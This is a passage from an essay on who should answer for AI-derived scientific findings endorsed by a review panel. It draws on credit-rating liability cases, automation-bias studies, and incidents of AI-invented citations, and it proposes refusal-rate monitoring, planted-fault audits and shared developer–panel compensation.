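The agencies also tried to avoid answering for their ratings. For years they argued in American courts that ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects much as it does newspaper editorials. That defence often worked, but in 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected it for ratings given only to a select group of investors. When the Justice Department sued Standard & Poor's in 2013, the company argued that its public statements about its independence and objectivity were too vague for investors to rely on. The judge disagreed, and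 in 2015 the company paid $1.375 billion to settle with the department and a group of states, without admitting it had broken the law.

An Australian court ruled more directly on what giving an opinion commits someone to. Local councils in New South Wales had bought complex notes that Standard & Poor's rated triple-A, and lost most of their money. In 2012 the Federal Court ruled that the rating implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it. Neither was true, partly because the agency had accepted an important figure from the bank that designed the notes. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014. The agency was therefore liable because of how it reached the rating, not simply because the notes failed. On that reasoning, a panel that took reasonable care would have a defence, and a patient injured by its error could claim compensation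 only under a separate promise.

In July 2010, Congress removed a rule that had shielded credit rating agencies from liability as experts when a company quoted their ratings in a prospectus. The agencies were still willing to rate securities, but they wouldn't accept an expert's liability for the ratings, so they refused to let companies quote them. Ford's finance arm then couldn't sell new securities backed by car loans, because other rules required the prospectus to include the ratings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended that requirement within days, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. A learned society could test its confidence in a finding by asking whether its members would still sign if they had to pay for a mistake.

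### How signing becomes routine

Even a body that can refuse to sign may gradually stop considering refusal. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, the students using it followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

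Experts also follow AI suggestions that are wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Being answerable may reduce these errors, but the evidence is mixed. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer of them when they knew they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment, telling professional pilots that they would be held accountable made no clear difference, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. If that result is general, making a panel answerable by contract will prevent fewer errors than choosing members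 who care about being right.

Outside the laboratory, volume and time pressure make the problem worse. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 refusals of payment in two months, after a computer program flagged the claims, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payments for routine care.

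More recent cases involve text that the signatory could have checked in minutes. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report, after Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. The same month, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that staff had used AI tools to draft orders, which were issued with serious errors before the usual review. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it had scanned, which their authors had signed and reviewers had accepted.

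About 1% of papers is not many, GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding them, and the people in these cases may have been unusually careless. But an invented reference is about the easiest AI error to catch, because anyone can look it up. The toxicologists have no such test for the finding itself, so they would get little warning that their attention was slipping. People tend to stop doing the rest of their work carefully, such as comparing model versions and reading audit reports, when it never turns up a problem.

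A panel could watch for this by publishing how often it refuses. Suppose one request in ten has a fault that a careful panel would notice. The chance that 50 requests in a row have none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a panel that had approved 50 in a row would probably have missed something. The panel could also have someone plant faults, such as a missing log or a changed model version, and count how many the members find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted faults would show whether the panel was still checking requests, though not whether it could detect a wrong answer from the AI system.

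### Should the developer answer alone?

Leaving the panel out and making the developer answer for the finding would keep the panel from becoming a crumple zone. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go mainly to people with what it calls prerequisite control and an expectation of personal benefit. The toxicology system's developer fits this description better than the panel does. The developer chose the training data, can change the system and will earn money if the compound succeeds. It can probably also afford to compensate patients. OpenAI accepted this kind of responsibility for its ten results in August.

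But if only the developer is answerable, it judges its own work. It decides what to disclose, whether an injury counts as a failure of the system, and how hard to look for the cause. Most patients couldn't tell whether it had done so honestly. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, describe an argument that people who can't directly assess an AI system's reliability must consider other things, such as whether the incentives and values of the institutions behind it favour reliability. A developer that would lose a large contract by admitting an error does badly by that standard. The developer may also close down, as Surgisphere did after the retractions.

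The panel and the developer can both be answerable for the error, and neither has to take over part of the other's responsibility. Kiener describes a crash with two causes. An engineer's software mistook a gap in the fog for a clear road and sped the car up, and the car's owner had fitted tyres that gripped badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole accident, because the presence of another cause excuses nobody. He thinks AI makes many people responsible rather than leaving a responsibility gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice.

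The panel and the developer can each refer an injured patient to the other, but they could prevent this by agreeing beforehand who does what. The developer could pay into a compensation fund held by an independent trustee, and give the panel access to its logs after any serious injury. Independent doctors could decide whether an injury meets the definition in the trial protocol. The panel would explain its endorsement to the patient, publish what the logs showed and withdraw the endorsement if necessary. It should also pay something itself when a claim it endorsed proves false, because a panel that risks only the developer's money has less reason to refuse the next request.
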